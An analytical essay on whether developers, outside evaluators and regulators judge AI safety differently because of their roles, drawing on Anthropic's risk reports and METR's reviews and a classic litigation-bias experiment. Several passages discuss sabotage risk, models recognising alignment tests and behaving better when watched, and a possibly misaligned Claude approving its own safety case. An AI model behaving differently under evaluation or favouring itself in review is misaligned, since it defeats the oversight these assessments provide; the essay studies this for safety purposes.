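# How institutional role shapes confidence among AI developers, auditors and regulators

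## Who judges whether an AI model is safe, and what would count as bias from their role

A safety assessment of an AI model is a judgement about how likely the model is to cause serious harm, and whether that risk is reason to delay, restrict or stop its training or release. The most important assessments are of frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. The harms range from help with cyberattacks to people losing control of AI systems altogether. Three groups make these judgements: the companies that train the models, including their safety teams ("developers"); outside organisations that test the models or review the companies' claims ("third-party evaluators"); and public bodies ("government assessors").

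Developers, auditors and regulators do not always sound equally sure that a model is safe. Confidence here means the probability a person gives to a claim, such as "this model will not cause a catastrophe". When a company's safety team is more confident than an outside evaluator, their jobs may explain the difference. That would mean the same person, with the same evidence, would worry less if the company employed them. But the two sides also know different things, and their existing views may have influenced which jobs they chose, so the difference in confidence alone doesn't show that the job caused it. Experiments in other fields have isolated the effect of a role, for instance by randomly assigning people to act as plaintiff or defendant. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on people who assess AI, so claims about them rest partly on inference from other fields.

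### The three groups

Safety staff at a developer receive their salaries, and usually shares or options, from the company whose models they assess. They see more than anyone outside the company, including unreleased models, training records and internal incidents. They use this material to write risk reports, which present arguments and evidence about how dangerous the company's models are. If they are too lenient, the company may release something that hurts people, while being too strict delays the company relative to its rivals. Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argued that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Companies do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI, for example, reported keeping its largest planned run of one kind of training on hold while smaller runs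 continued. The company's leaders make such decisions, and they can also overrule or dismiss the safety staff.

These incentives have not made the staff complacent. Benton describes many former colleagues as terrified of the systems they are building, and cites Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Any theory of how being paid by a developer affects people's beliefs has to explain why some employees have these fears and keep working there.

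METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit third-party evaluator in Berkeley, California, has worked with most of the large AI developers. Donations fund most of its work. Its listed supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free tokens, the units by which companies measure and sell use of their models.

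METR's access to the models it evaluates varies widely. METR lists 15 evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, and three of them, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, involved no cooperation from the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had brought METR staff into the company as embedded evaluators. There are six of them, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

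An evaluator loses credibility if it wrongly clears a model or raises a false alarm, and after a false alarm the company may also be less willing to work with it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because the free tokens it receives are worth money, its staff have close social ties to people at the companies, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. The point about access is stronger than the one about tokens, since METR could in principle buy tokens with donations, but only Anthropic can provide access to its unreleased models. An evaluator's staff may also be assessing a future employer, as METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it must compete with the AI companies for staff. Donors, on the other hand, may push evaluators towards alarm, since people who fund the study of AI catastrophes mostly fear one.

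Journalists and companies often call such organisations auditors. An auditor in the usual sense checks an organisation's claims against a standard, for readers who cannot check them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to build that profession for AI, partly because much of the relevant information is legitimately secret and partly because companies in other industries have a poor record of assessing themselves. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that the field is ready. She points out that no settled method exists for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that most of the companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or refute.

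Taxpayers fund the government assessors, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European AI Office. These assessors see what the law compels developers to show, or what developers volunteer. An official who clears a model that then does damage can expect an inquiry. Needless delay harms firms and users, who will seldom trace the harm to a particular official, although ministers who want economic growth or a lead over another country press officials to avoid delay. The main structural difference from METR's position is that ministers and legislatures can cut a government assessor's budget or rewrite its mandate, but a developer cannot. Governments can also affect a release just by asking. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a limited preview for a small group of partners because the US government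 had requested it.

### Different facts, different people

Suppose a developer's safety lead says a new model is safe to release, and an outside evaluator says it is not. The disagreement could have one or more of five causes. The two people may have different information or different thresholds for action, or their jobs may select for different kinds of people. One or both may be deliberately shading their public statements, or their role may be affecting what they privately believe. Only the last two causes are biases that the role produces.

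The most ordinary explanation for disagreement is that the parties have different information. METR (2026), reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, said that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but agreed after seeing later evidence. Its judgement changed while its role stayed the same. The stated aim of the embedding arrangement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. If that works, differences in information will explain less of whatever disagreement remains.

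A selection effect is a difference between groups that arises because people with certain views choose certain jobs, or because employers choose people with those views. Benton left Anthropic's safety team believing that AI companies were about to impose unprecedented risk on society, and took a job at METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported a similar move from Google by Josh Engels, whom METR now lists among its technical staff.

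Moves like these widen the gap between groups even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose five people on a company team put the risk from a model at 1, 1, 2, 6 and 10%, an average of 4%, and four evaluators put it at 3, 4, 5 and 8%, an average of 5%. If the company's most worried member joins the evaluators, the company's average falls to 2.5% and the evaluators' rises to 6%, so the gap grows from 1 percentage point to 3.5. An observer who compared only the averages might conclude that working for a developer makes people complacent.

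### The decision threshold

A statement such as "this model is safe enough to release" combines a judgement of how likely harm is with a judgement of how likely it would have to be to justify holding the model back. The second likelihood is the decision threshold. Let p be the probability that the model causes serious harm if released, H the loss if it does, and D the loss from delaying a model that would have been harmless.

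| | Model would cause harm (probability p) | Model would be harmless (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | H | 0 |
| Hold back | 0 | D |

On average, releasing costs p × H and holding back costs (1 − p) × D. Holding back is therefore the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × D.

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (D + H) > D, or

p > D / (D + H).

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of H to D, so the unit of loss does not matter.

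Two assessors can both believe that p is 2% and still make different decisions. One regards the harm as 20 times as bad as needless delay (H = 20, D = 1), so the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This assessor releases the model, because the expected loss is 0.40 from release and 0.98 from delay. The other regards the harm as 99 times as bad, so the threshold is 1/100, or 1%. This assessor holds the model back, because the expected loss is 1.98 from release and still 0.98 from delay. The two agree on the facts, but journalists would still describe one as confident and the other as worried.

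A job can change the threshold without changing p. Cotra notes that outside scientists would suffer from a loss of control like everyone else but stand to gain much less than company employees from going faster, which makes their D smaller. Beliefs about rivals can also change the threshold. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that if their company stops, less conscientious people will take its place. If holding back prevents only a fraction r of the harm, because a competitor soon releases something similar, the expected saving shrinks to p × r × H and the threshold rises to D / (D + rH). With r at one quarter, the stricter assessor's threshold rises from 1% to about 3.9%, so that assessor would now release the model.

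An employee who counts a personal stake in the company as part of D weighs losses differently from the public, and the public may well object. That dispute is about whose losses count and how much, so more evidence about the model will not resolve it. However, r, which is how much a pause would achieve, is a factual question. A developer has an obvious interest in answering "very little", so its estimate of r can be biased in the ordinary sense even when everyone agrees about the model itself.

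A decision is therefore also poor evidence of belief. When a company releases a model, outsiders can infer only that its p was below its threshold, and they know neither number.

### Shading and sincere belief

Shading means publicly stating more or less confidence than one privately holds. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Markus Brinsa, 2026) describes a possible case. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it, but acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public wording was firmer than the private analysis, but it is unclear why, since a writer might drop a qualification to mislead or just to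 save space. Evaluators also have reasons to choose their words carefully. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's (2026) post about its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

A role effect is a change in a person's judgement caused by their position, with evidence and ability held fixed. When the effect is on private belief, the person sincerely believes what they say. One likely mechanism is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret evidence in favour of one's own side. A safety researcher who hopes a model will pass may look hard for flaws in a test it failed but accept a test it passed with little scrutiny, without noticing the difference. An evaluator whose standing depends on finding problems can make the same mistake in reverse.

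Bias from a role need not involve crude self-interest. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Shaya Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, believes that the company selects for altruistic people and sees the danger in their altruism. Staff who think Anthropic is likelier than its competitors to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. This argument is primarily about decisions, so altruism could affect only the threshold for acceptable risk. It becomes an argument about a role effect if people who have accepted the compromises also come to think the risk is smaller.

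The two biases call for different remedies. To reduce shading, a regulator could make companies publish the underlying analysis, protect employees who contradict the official line, or punish misleading statements. These measures would do little about a role effect, because a person affected by it sincerely believes what they say. Reducing a role effect requires changing the role itself, for instance by changing who selects and pays the assessor.

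### Calibration and rare catastrophes

Even proof that the two sides privately believe different things would not show which side was wrong. The usual way to find out is to measure calibration, which is how closely the probabilities people state match how often the predicted events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within months because it rains often.

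Catastrophes from AI models do not provide that kind of record. Suppose one assessor gives every new model a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another gives it 0.1%. The chance that 15 releases (the number of METR's evaluation reports) would all pass without a catastrophe is 86% if the first assessor is right and 98.5% if the second is. Such a record would therefore favour the second assessor by odds of only about 1.15 to 1. If the first assessor is right, it would take about 300 releases for the chance of seeing no catastrophe to fall below 5%.

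Even this calculation is generous, because it treats each release as an independent draw at a constant risk, while frontier models change quickly. Cotra argues that nobody can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI systems that improve their successors might suddenly produce far more dangerous ones. A long period without incidents among weaker models would then be little evidence about the risk from later ones. The record also leaves out the cases that caused most concern, since models that an assessor succeeds in holding back have no outcome to score, and the worst outcomes might leave nobody to do the scoring.

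Assessors can usefully build a track record by predicting more common events, such as how a model will perform on a test or how many security incidents it will cause in its first months of use. But assessors who are well calibrated on these events may not be well calibrated on catastrophes, especially ones that would happen in a way that has never been seen before.

### What a clean test needs

Researchers can detect a role effect without knowing the true probability of catastrophe. They need a comparison in which only the role differs, which requires three conditions.

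An experiment that tests for bias from role must show everyone the same evidence, so that differences in information can't explain differences in judgment. It must also assign roles at random, for example by tossing a coin to decide who represents the developer and who acts as the evaluator. With enough participants, the two groups then start out alike on average, including in how worried they were beforehand. Participants must be rewarded for the accuracy of an answer they give in private, which removes the motive to shade that answer to suit their role. Asking for a probability rather than a release decision keeps the answer separate from how much risk each participant would accept.

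A quadratic penalty is one way to set the reward. The participant states a probability q and loses (1 − q)² if the event happens, or q² if it does not. Someone who believes the true probability is p expects to lose

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²,

and this is smallest when q equals p, so an honest answer pays best. If people in the developer's role still state lower risks than people in the evaluator's role, the role has changed what they believe, or at least what they are willing to bet on.

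People who change jobs are the closest thing AI now has to this, but they fall well short of it. Zarkesh left Anthropic about three months before writing, spent much of that time in hundreds of conversations with people outside the company, and was surprised by how much the change of surroundings shifted an already critical view of it. The shift may show a role effect wearing off, but new information could have produced the same change. Zarkesh's doubts also began before the departure, which is a selection effect. The comparison lacks the figure Zarkesh would have given in the same week, on the same evidence, while still an employee.

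An experiment on AI assessors would also need a question with a known answer. Asking about catastrophe would not work, for the same reasons that calibration does not. The organisers could give every participant the same partial file on a real model, assign roles at random, and ask for the probability that a further test, already run but not shown to them, had found a particular dangerous capability.

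## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its Claude models, and METR has reviewed several of them. The two organisations judge the same models from largely shared evidence, so differences in information explain less of their disagreement than they usually would. However, Anthropic's staff built the models and know things they never wrote down. They also write each report as an argument that the risk is low, while METR's task is to look for weak points in that argument. The headline verdicts are phrases such as "low" and "very low", so two people can agree on a verdict with rather different estimates of the risk.

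### Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025

The first report was practice for obligations that Anthropic might later take on under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the dangers of more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act against people's intentions in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low, though not fully negligible.

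Their case rested on three general claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. They also went through nine ways sabotage might lead to disaster, such as corrupting safety research or interfering with decisions in major governments, and argued that each added little risk.

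For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted copy of the report, examined internal test data and interviewed key employees. It asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. It then graded 16 claims, from the overall conclusion to the individual routes to disaster. METR fully agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, on hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It found a significant problem with the reasoning or evidence behind five of the 16, but none that it thought would overturn the conclusion.

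METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of simple, "instinctual" reasoning towards bad ends without this being obvious from Anthropic's tests. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but METR still thought such reasoning unlikely, because of its experience with previous models and because Opus 4 was not very capable. It therefore reached the same conclusion as Anthropic while relying less on Anthropic's tests. Some of METR's smaller objections were also about the strength of Anthropic's evidence. For example, Anthropic took the fact that people could easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model could not carry out complicated plans, and METR thought this was barely evidence at all.

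Anthropic and METR disagreed more at first than the published documents suggest. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and answered some of the objections directly. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from missing explanations that Anthropic could supply. The verdicts are also loosely worded. METR called the risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body of the same review, so a one-step difference between two reviewers' ratings is weak evidence that they disagree.

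### Claude Opus 4.6, March and May 2026

In March 2026 METR finished assessing Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published reviews of two versions of the report and recommended that readers use its review of the version it had originally received. Readers could now see the disagreement as it stood before Anthropic responded.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed with Anthropic, accepting that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions (those that conflict with its developers' intentions) was "very low but not negligible". But it found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was over the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, the set of tests that look for misaligned actions. A model that recognises a test may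 behave better in it than elsewhere, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of its abilities. Part of METR's confidence therefore came from being able to wait and see what happened, which Anthropic could not do because it had to make its case when the model was new.

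The disagreement was sharper in May, when METR published its assessment of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR accepted it anyway because of later evidence, which included its own tests of the model.

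Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

A single answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question and all say no. If a quarter of the whole staff would have said yes, a random sample of ten would contain no yes about 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). With only nine answers, that chance rises to 7.5%, and a yes from the tenth person would have meant the result was not unanimous.

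The mistake favoured Anthropic's conclusion, which is consistent with self-serving bias, but one clerical error is very weak evidence of it. If such errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance that five in a row would favour the company is about 3%, so a long run of them would be evidence of bias. Even then, an investigator would have to allow for critical reviewers checking hardest for errors that help the author's case.

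METR's other objection turned out to matter more. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI might greatly speed up AI research before that happened, which could also be dangerous.

### How two reviewers can read one clean test differently

A calculation with invented numbers shows how METR and Anthropic could start with the same beliefs, see the same test results and end with different levels of confidence.

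Suppose two reviewers each think there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and then it passes an alignment test. What they should now believe depends on how likely a dangerous model was to pass. Let k be the probability that a dangerous model passes, divided by the probability that a safe one does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

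P(dangerous | pass) = 0.1k / (0.1k + 0.9).

One reviewer thinks a dangerous model is a tenth as likely to pass as a safe one (k = 1/10), so the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.01 / 0.91, or about 1.1%. The other thinks a dangerous model might recognise the test and puts k at 1/3, so the chance falls only to about 3.6%.

Suppose the company then releases the model, a few weeks pass without a major incident, and both reviewers think this was half as likely to happen with a dangerous model as with a safe one.

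| Value of k | Chance of danger after the test | Chance of danger after the quiet weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1/3 | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 1 (the test is useless) | 10% | 5.3% |

The more sceptical reviewer now puts the risk at 1.8%, and might well call it "very low" while criticising the test as weak. METR took roughly this position in March. The two reviewers' estimates still differ by a factor of three, but their verdicts may not reflect that difference.

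Nobody has measured k for catastrophic behaviour, but METR staff have since found more reason to worry about it. In a 16 November 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe using AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looked fake. This result supports a higher k but doesn't show how much higher, because a model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it.

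People's roles are also likely to affect their estimates when they have to guess a number. An employee may sincerely guess 1/10 and an evaluator 1/3, and nobody could show from the existing evidence that either was unreasonable. If researchers measured k and the two then agreed, we would know that the missing measurement had allowed them to disagree, but not why each had guessed as they did.

### The August 2026 report

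Anthropic became less reassuring in its August 2026 report, which covered models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less conviction than before, because its best tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be informative. It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. Anthropic said all this before METR published its reviews of the report. If working for a developer makes people too confident, it did not stop them here from revising their views toward higher risk.

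Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight main claims, one of which depends heavily on how the evidence is combined. In that claim, Anthropic said that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and still unknown to the company, was "very unlikely". It based its four supporting arguments on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training the models actually received, and the alignment assessment. None of the four alone supported a conclusion stronger than "unlikely", and two supported only "somewhat unlikely".

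Several weak arguments can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Four independent arguments that each cut the odds of danger to a third would together cut them to 1/81 of their original value. But if all four fail in the same circumstances, such as when a model is good at appearing well behaved, together they could cut the odds to little less than a third. Anthropic lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which is close to METR's objection in March. By August, both the company and its reviewer accepted that the problem existed, but they could still disagree about how much it should lower their confidence.

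Some readers thought Anthropic gave such admissions too little weight. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that the company conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged. This can be a sign of motivated reasoning, but it is also the correct response to a valid but minor objection. To tell which it was, a reader would need to know how much each concession changed the company's estimate, and phrases like "somewhat unlikely" do not show that.

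Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section for METR on 20 October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Reviewers who have only the developer's report can test its reasoning but have little chance of finding evidence that the developer overlooked or left out, so any agreement would mainly concern the quality of the argument.

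METR had far more information for its review of the automated research section, published on 5 November, including the private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the point at which the company's policy treats automated research as a more serious concern. This time METR disputed one of Anthropic's judgements as well as the argument for it.

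### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic's August report put the speed-up from AI at less than two times in its public version and just under two times in its private version. Brinsa reports that METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

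METR then published its own estimate, after the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

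The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

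METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR described much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations and said that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it.

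Outsiders have looked for other explanations. In a recent entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that coding agents were not yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic may have had the same one-off jump a year later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of the continuing speed-up in October 2026 to AI, partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see.

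### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the company had already met it. Cotra was giving a personal opinion, not METR's, and did not take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted version.

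Cotra says the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

This rule can be read in several ways. Under METR's central figures, progress is twice as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, so AI alone would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast. If the rule requires AI to double the rate by itself, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate, assuming the same 80% share. On Cotra's reading, the rule requires only that the total rate has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. The result also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was relatively slow,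 which may make the later increase look larger than it would against a faster period.

Even when people agree on a definition, a threshold can turn a small difference in belief into opposite answers. Suppose one person's best estimate of the speed-up is 1.9 and another's is 2.1, and both have bell-shaped uncertainty with a standard deviation of 0.4. The first puts the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 at 40% and the second at 60%. Asked whether the speed-up exceeds 2, the first would say no and the second yes. The difference between Anthropic's "just under two" and METR's "about twice" is even smaller than in this example, and much smaller than the width of METR's range, 1.3 to 3.

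The word "speed-up" also covers several quantities. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how this could be consistent with overall progress that is only twice as fast. Progress in capabilities comes from more computing power and from better methods. If a share c of past progress came from growth in computing power, and that growth has not changed, then methods must improve faster by a factor of

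(2 − c) / (1 − c)

to double the total. With c at one third this is 2.5, and with c at one half it is 3, matching the range that Cotra considers reasonable. Better methods in turn require both labour and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of improvement grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 3 requires 9 times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty in METR's figures and gets a range of about 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to perhaps 10 because new ideas become harder to find.

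The developer has sometimes given the more alarming figure in these disputes. Anthropic had said that a fourfold speed-up of its labour from AI was consistent with its own experience, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls such a speed-up very unlikely. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR's report came out.

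Faster automation of research is a risk, so in these instances Anthropic's estimates implied more danger than its critics' did. This may be because Anthropic had better information, since METR raised its estimate after seeing the internal data. Anthropic's incentives are also mixed, because a high productivity figure helps to sell Claude, but a figure of two or more brings the company to its own threshold.

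People in the same organisation also disagree. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from this figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, but noted that others at METR disagreed. METR's assessment team was also not unanimous about its main conclusion in November, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. If working for a developer or an evaluator affects such estimates, colleagues still differ widely.

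### Reviews by Anthropic's staff and by Claude

METR's reviewers and the people who write Anthropic's reports have different employers and different tasks. An internal reviewer also critiques the report but works for Anthropic, which helps separate the effect of employer from that of task. For the October 2025 report, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote an internal review on behalf of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and Anthropic published it alongside METR's.

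If internal critics found as many faults as METR in the same material, that would suggest that METR's doubts come from the task of reviewing. If they found fewer, the reviewer's employer would be a better explanation. However, METR read a draft of the internal review while preparing its own, so agreement between the two reviews would not count as two independent judgements. A better comparison would prevent each reviewer from seeing the other's review until both were finished, and ask each for a probability on every claim.

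Selection would remain a problem. Hubinger is very worried about AI and is not a typical company loyalist. Anthropic may give this job to its more worried employees, just as METR may attract worried people from outside. An internal review could then be as harsh as METR's because the two organisations had picked similar critics, even if working for the company does make people more confident.

In August 2026 Anthropic added Claude as a reviewer. The company's risk report includes about two pages of Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, directly after Anthropic's own overall verdict. Claude has no salary or shares, but Anthropic trained it, and it was judging an argument about the safety of Claude models.

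Language models can rate their own work too favourably. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng had models score their own summaries and those written by other models and by people. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that human judges considered equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could also recognise their own writing at rates better than chance. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, the favouritism rose and fell with that ability. Bowman is also the first author of Anthropic's pilot report.

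Those experiments used much older models and concerned the quality of short texts. In the August report, Claude judged a safety case about its own model family. That is a different kind of self-assessment, so the bias might be weaker, stronger or absent. Researchers could test this by giving several companies' models the same safety case, changing only the name of the assessed model, and checking whether each model was more lenient when the name was its own.

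Even without leniency, approval from Claude would be weak evidence of safety. A model with dangerous goals would have a strong reason to approve a report that called it safe, so it might be at least as likely to do so as a harmless model. If the two are equally likely to approve, k equals 1 in the earlier calculation and the chance of danger stays at 10%. Criticism from Claude is more useful because people can check an objection themselves, whatever Claude's motives.

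### Role, expertise, timing and the task of finding faults

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusions about catastrophic risk in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026, but each time had reservations about the arguments for them. The task of reviewing would by itself produce much of this pattern. A critic reading an argument that the risk is low will mostly find reasons why it might be higher, because those are the weaknesses such an argument can have. The same critic might find reasons for reassurance in a report arguing that a model was dangerous. Giving METR and Anthropic's staff such a report to review would be a simple way to distinguish a habit of criticism from a tendency towards alarm, but nobody has done this.

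In March and May, METR had evidence of safety that had emerged since Anthropic wrote its reports, so the two sides agreed more on their conclusions than on the argument. In November, the delay may have made their conclusions differ more. METR had seen data up to October when it judged whether the July models had crossed the threshold, and by then the acceleration was easier to recognise. Anthropic's statement in its securities filing also came almost three months after its August report, so the difference between "not yet" and "may imminently" could reflect a real change at the company.

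Differences in expertise explain some of the objections. METR had studied how inaccurately people answer survey questions about AI's effect on their work, and it used that research in May. Anthropic's staff know more about how they trained the models, which may justify some confidence that an outsider cannot share.

The figure of 1.97 is harder to explain in these ways. It came from Anthropic's own private report, so both sides had the numbers behind it, and no later event was needed to interpret it. Anthropic still preferred "less than two" and METR "roughly two". Anthropic also wrote in the private report that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which is consistent with its public statement. That suggests a sincere belief, although the staff who wrote the private version may have known that METR would read it. A role effect could explain Anthropic's position, as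 could an honest judgement that this one indicator overstated the speed-up. Anthropic also sets the threshold, and had changed its definition since the February report, so it could favour itself through the definition without misjudging any evidence.

METR's position deserves the same suspicion. An evaluator that depends on a company for access can comfortably accept a risk report's conclusion while criticising its argument, because this shows independence without telling the company that its model is unsafe. An honest reviewer would also respond this way to a fairly safe model with a badly argued risk report. METR's November review is some evidence that it does not simply defer to Anthropic, since it disputed Anthropic's position on the threshold when it had more access to lose than ever before. A harder test would be a model that METR privately considered too dangerous to release, and none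 of these reviews concerned one.

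## Plaintiffs and defendants who read the same case file

The effect of role on confidence is hard to isolate among people who assess AI models, because they chose their jobs and a developer's staff seldom know exactly what an outside evaluator knows. In the 1990s, three economists and a law professor, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Colin Camerer and Samuel Issacharoff, avoided both problems by giving students the same case file and randomly assigning each student to a side. They were studying why people go to court when a settlement would be cheaper, but their design also tests for a role effect.

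### The motorcycle case

The file concerned a motorcyclist who was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) reports that each student read the same 27 pages of testimony, adapted from a real Texas case, and knew that the opponent had read them too. The students also knew that a Texas judge had decided the case on the same material, but they did not know that the judge had awarded $30,560.

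Before negotiating, each student wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement, and guessed the judge's award. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned $1. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle. The defendant started with $10 and gave the plaintiff $1 for every $10,000 of the settlement. Every five minutes, both students submitted a bid. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint. If not, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees. If they had no deal after six rounds, the judge's award applied.

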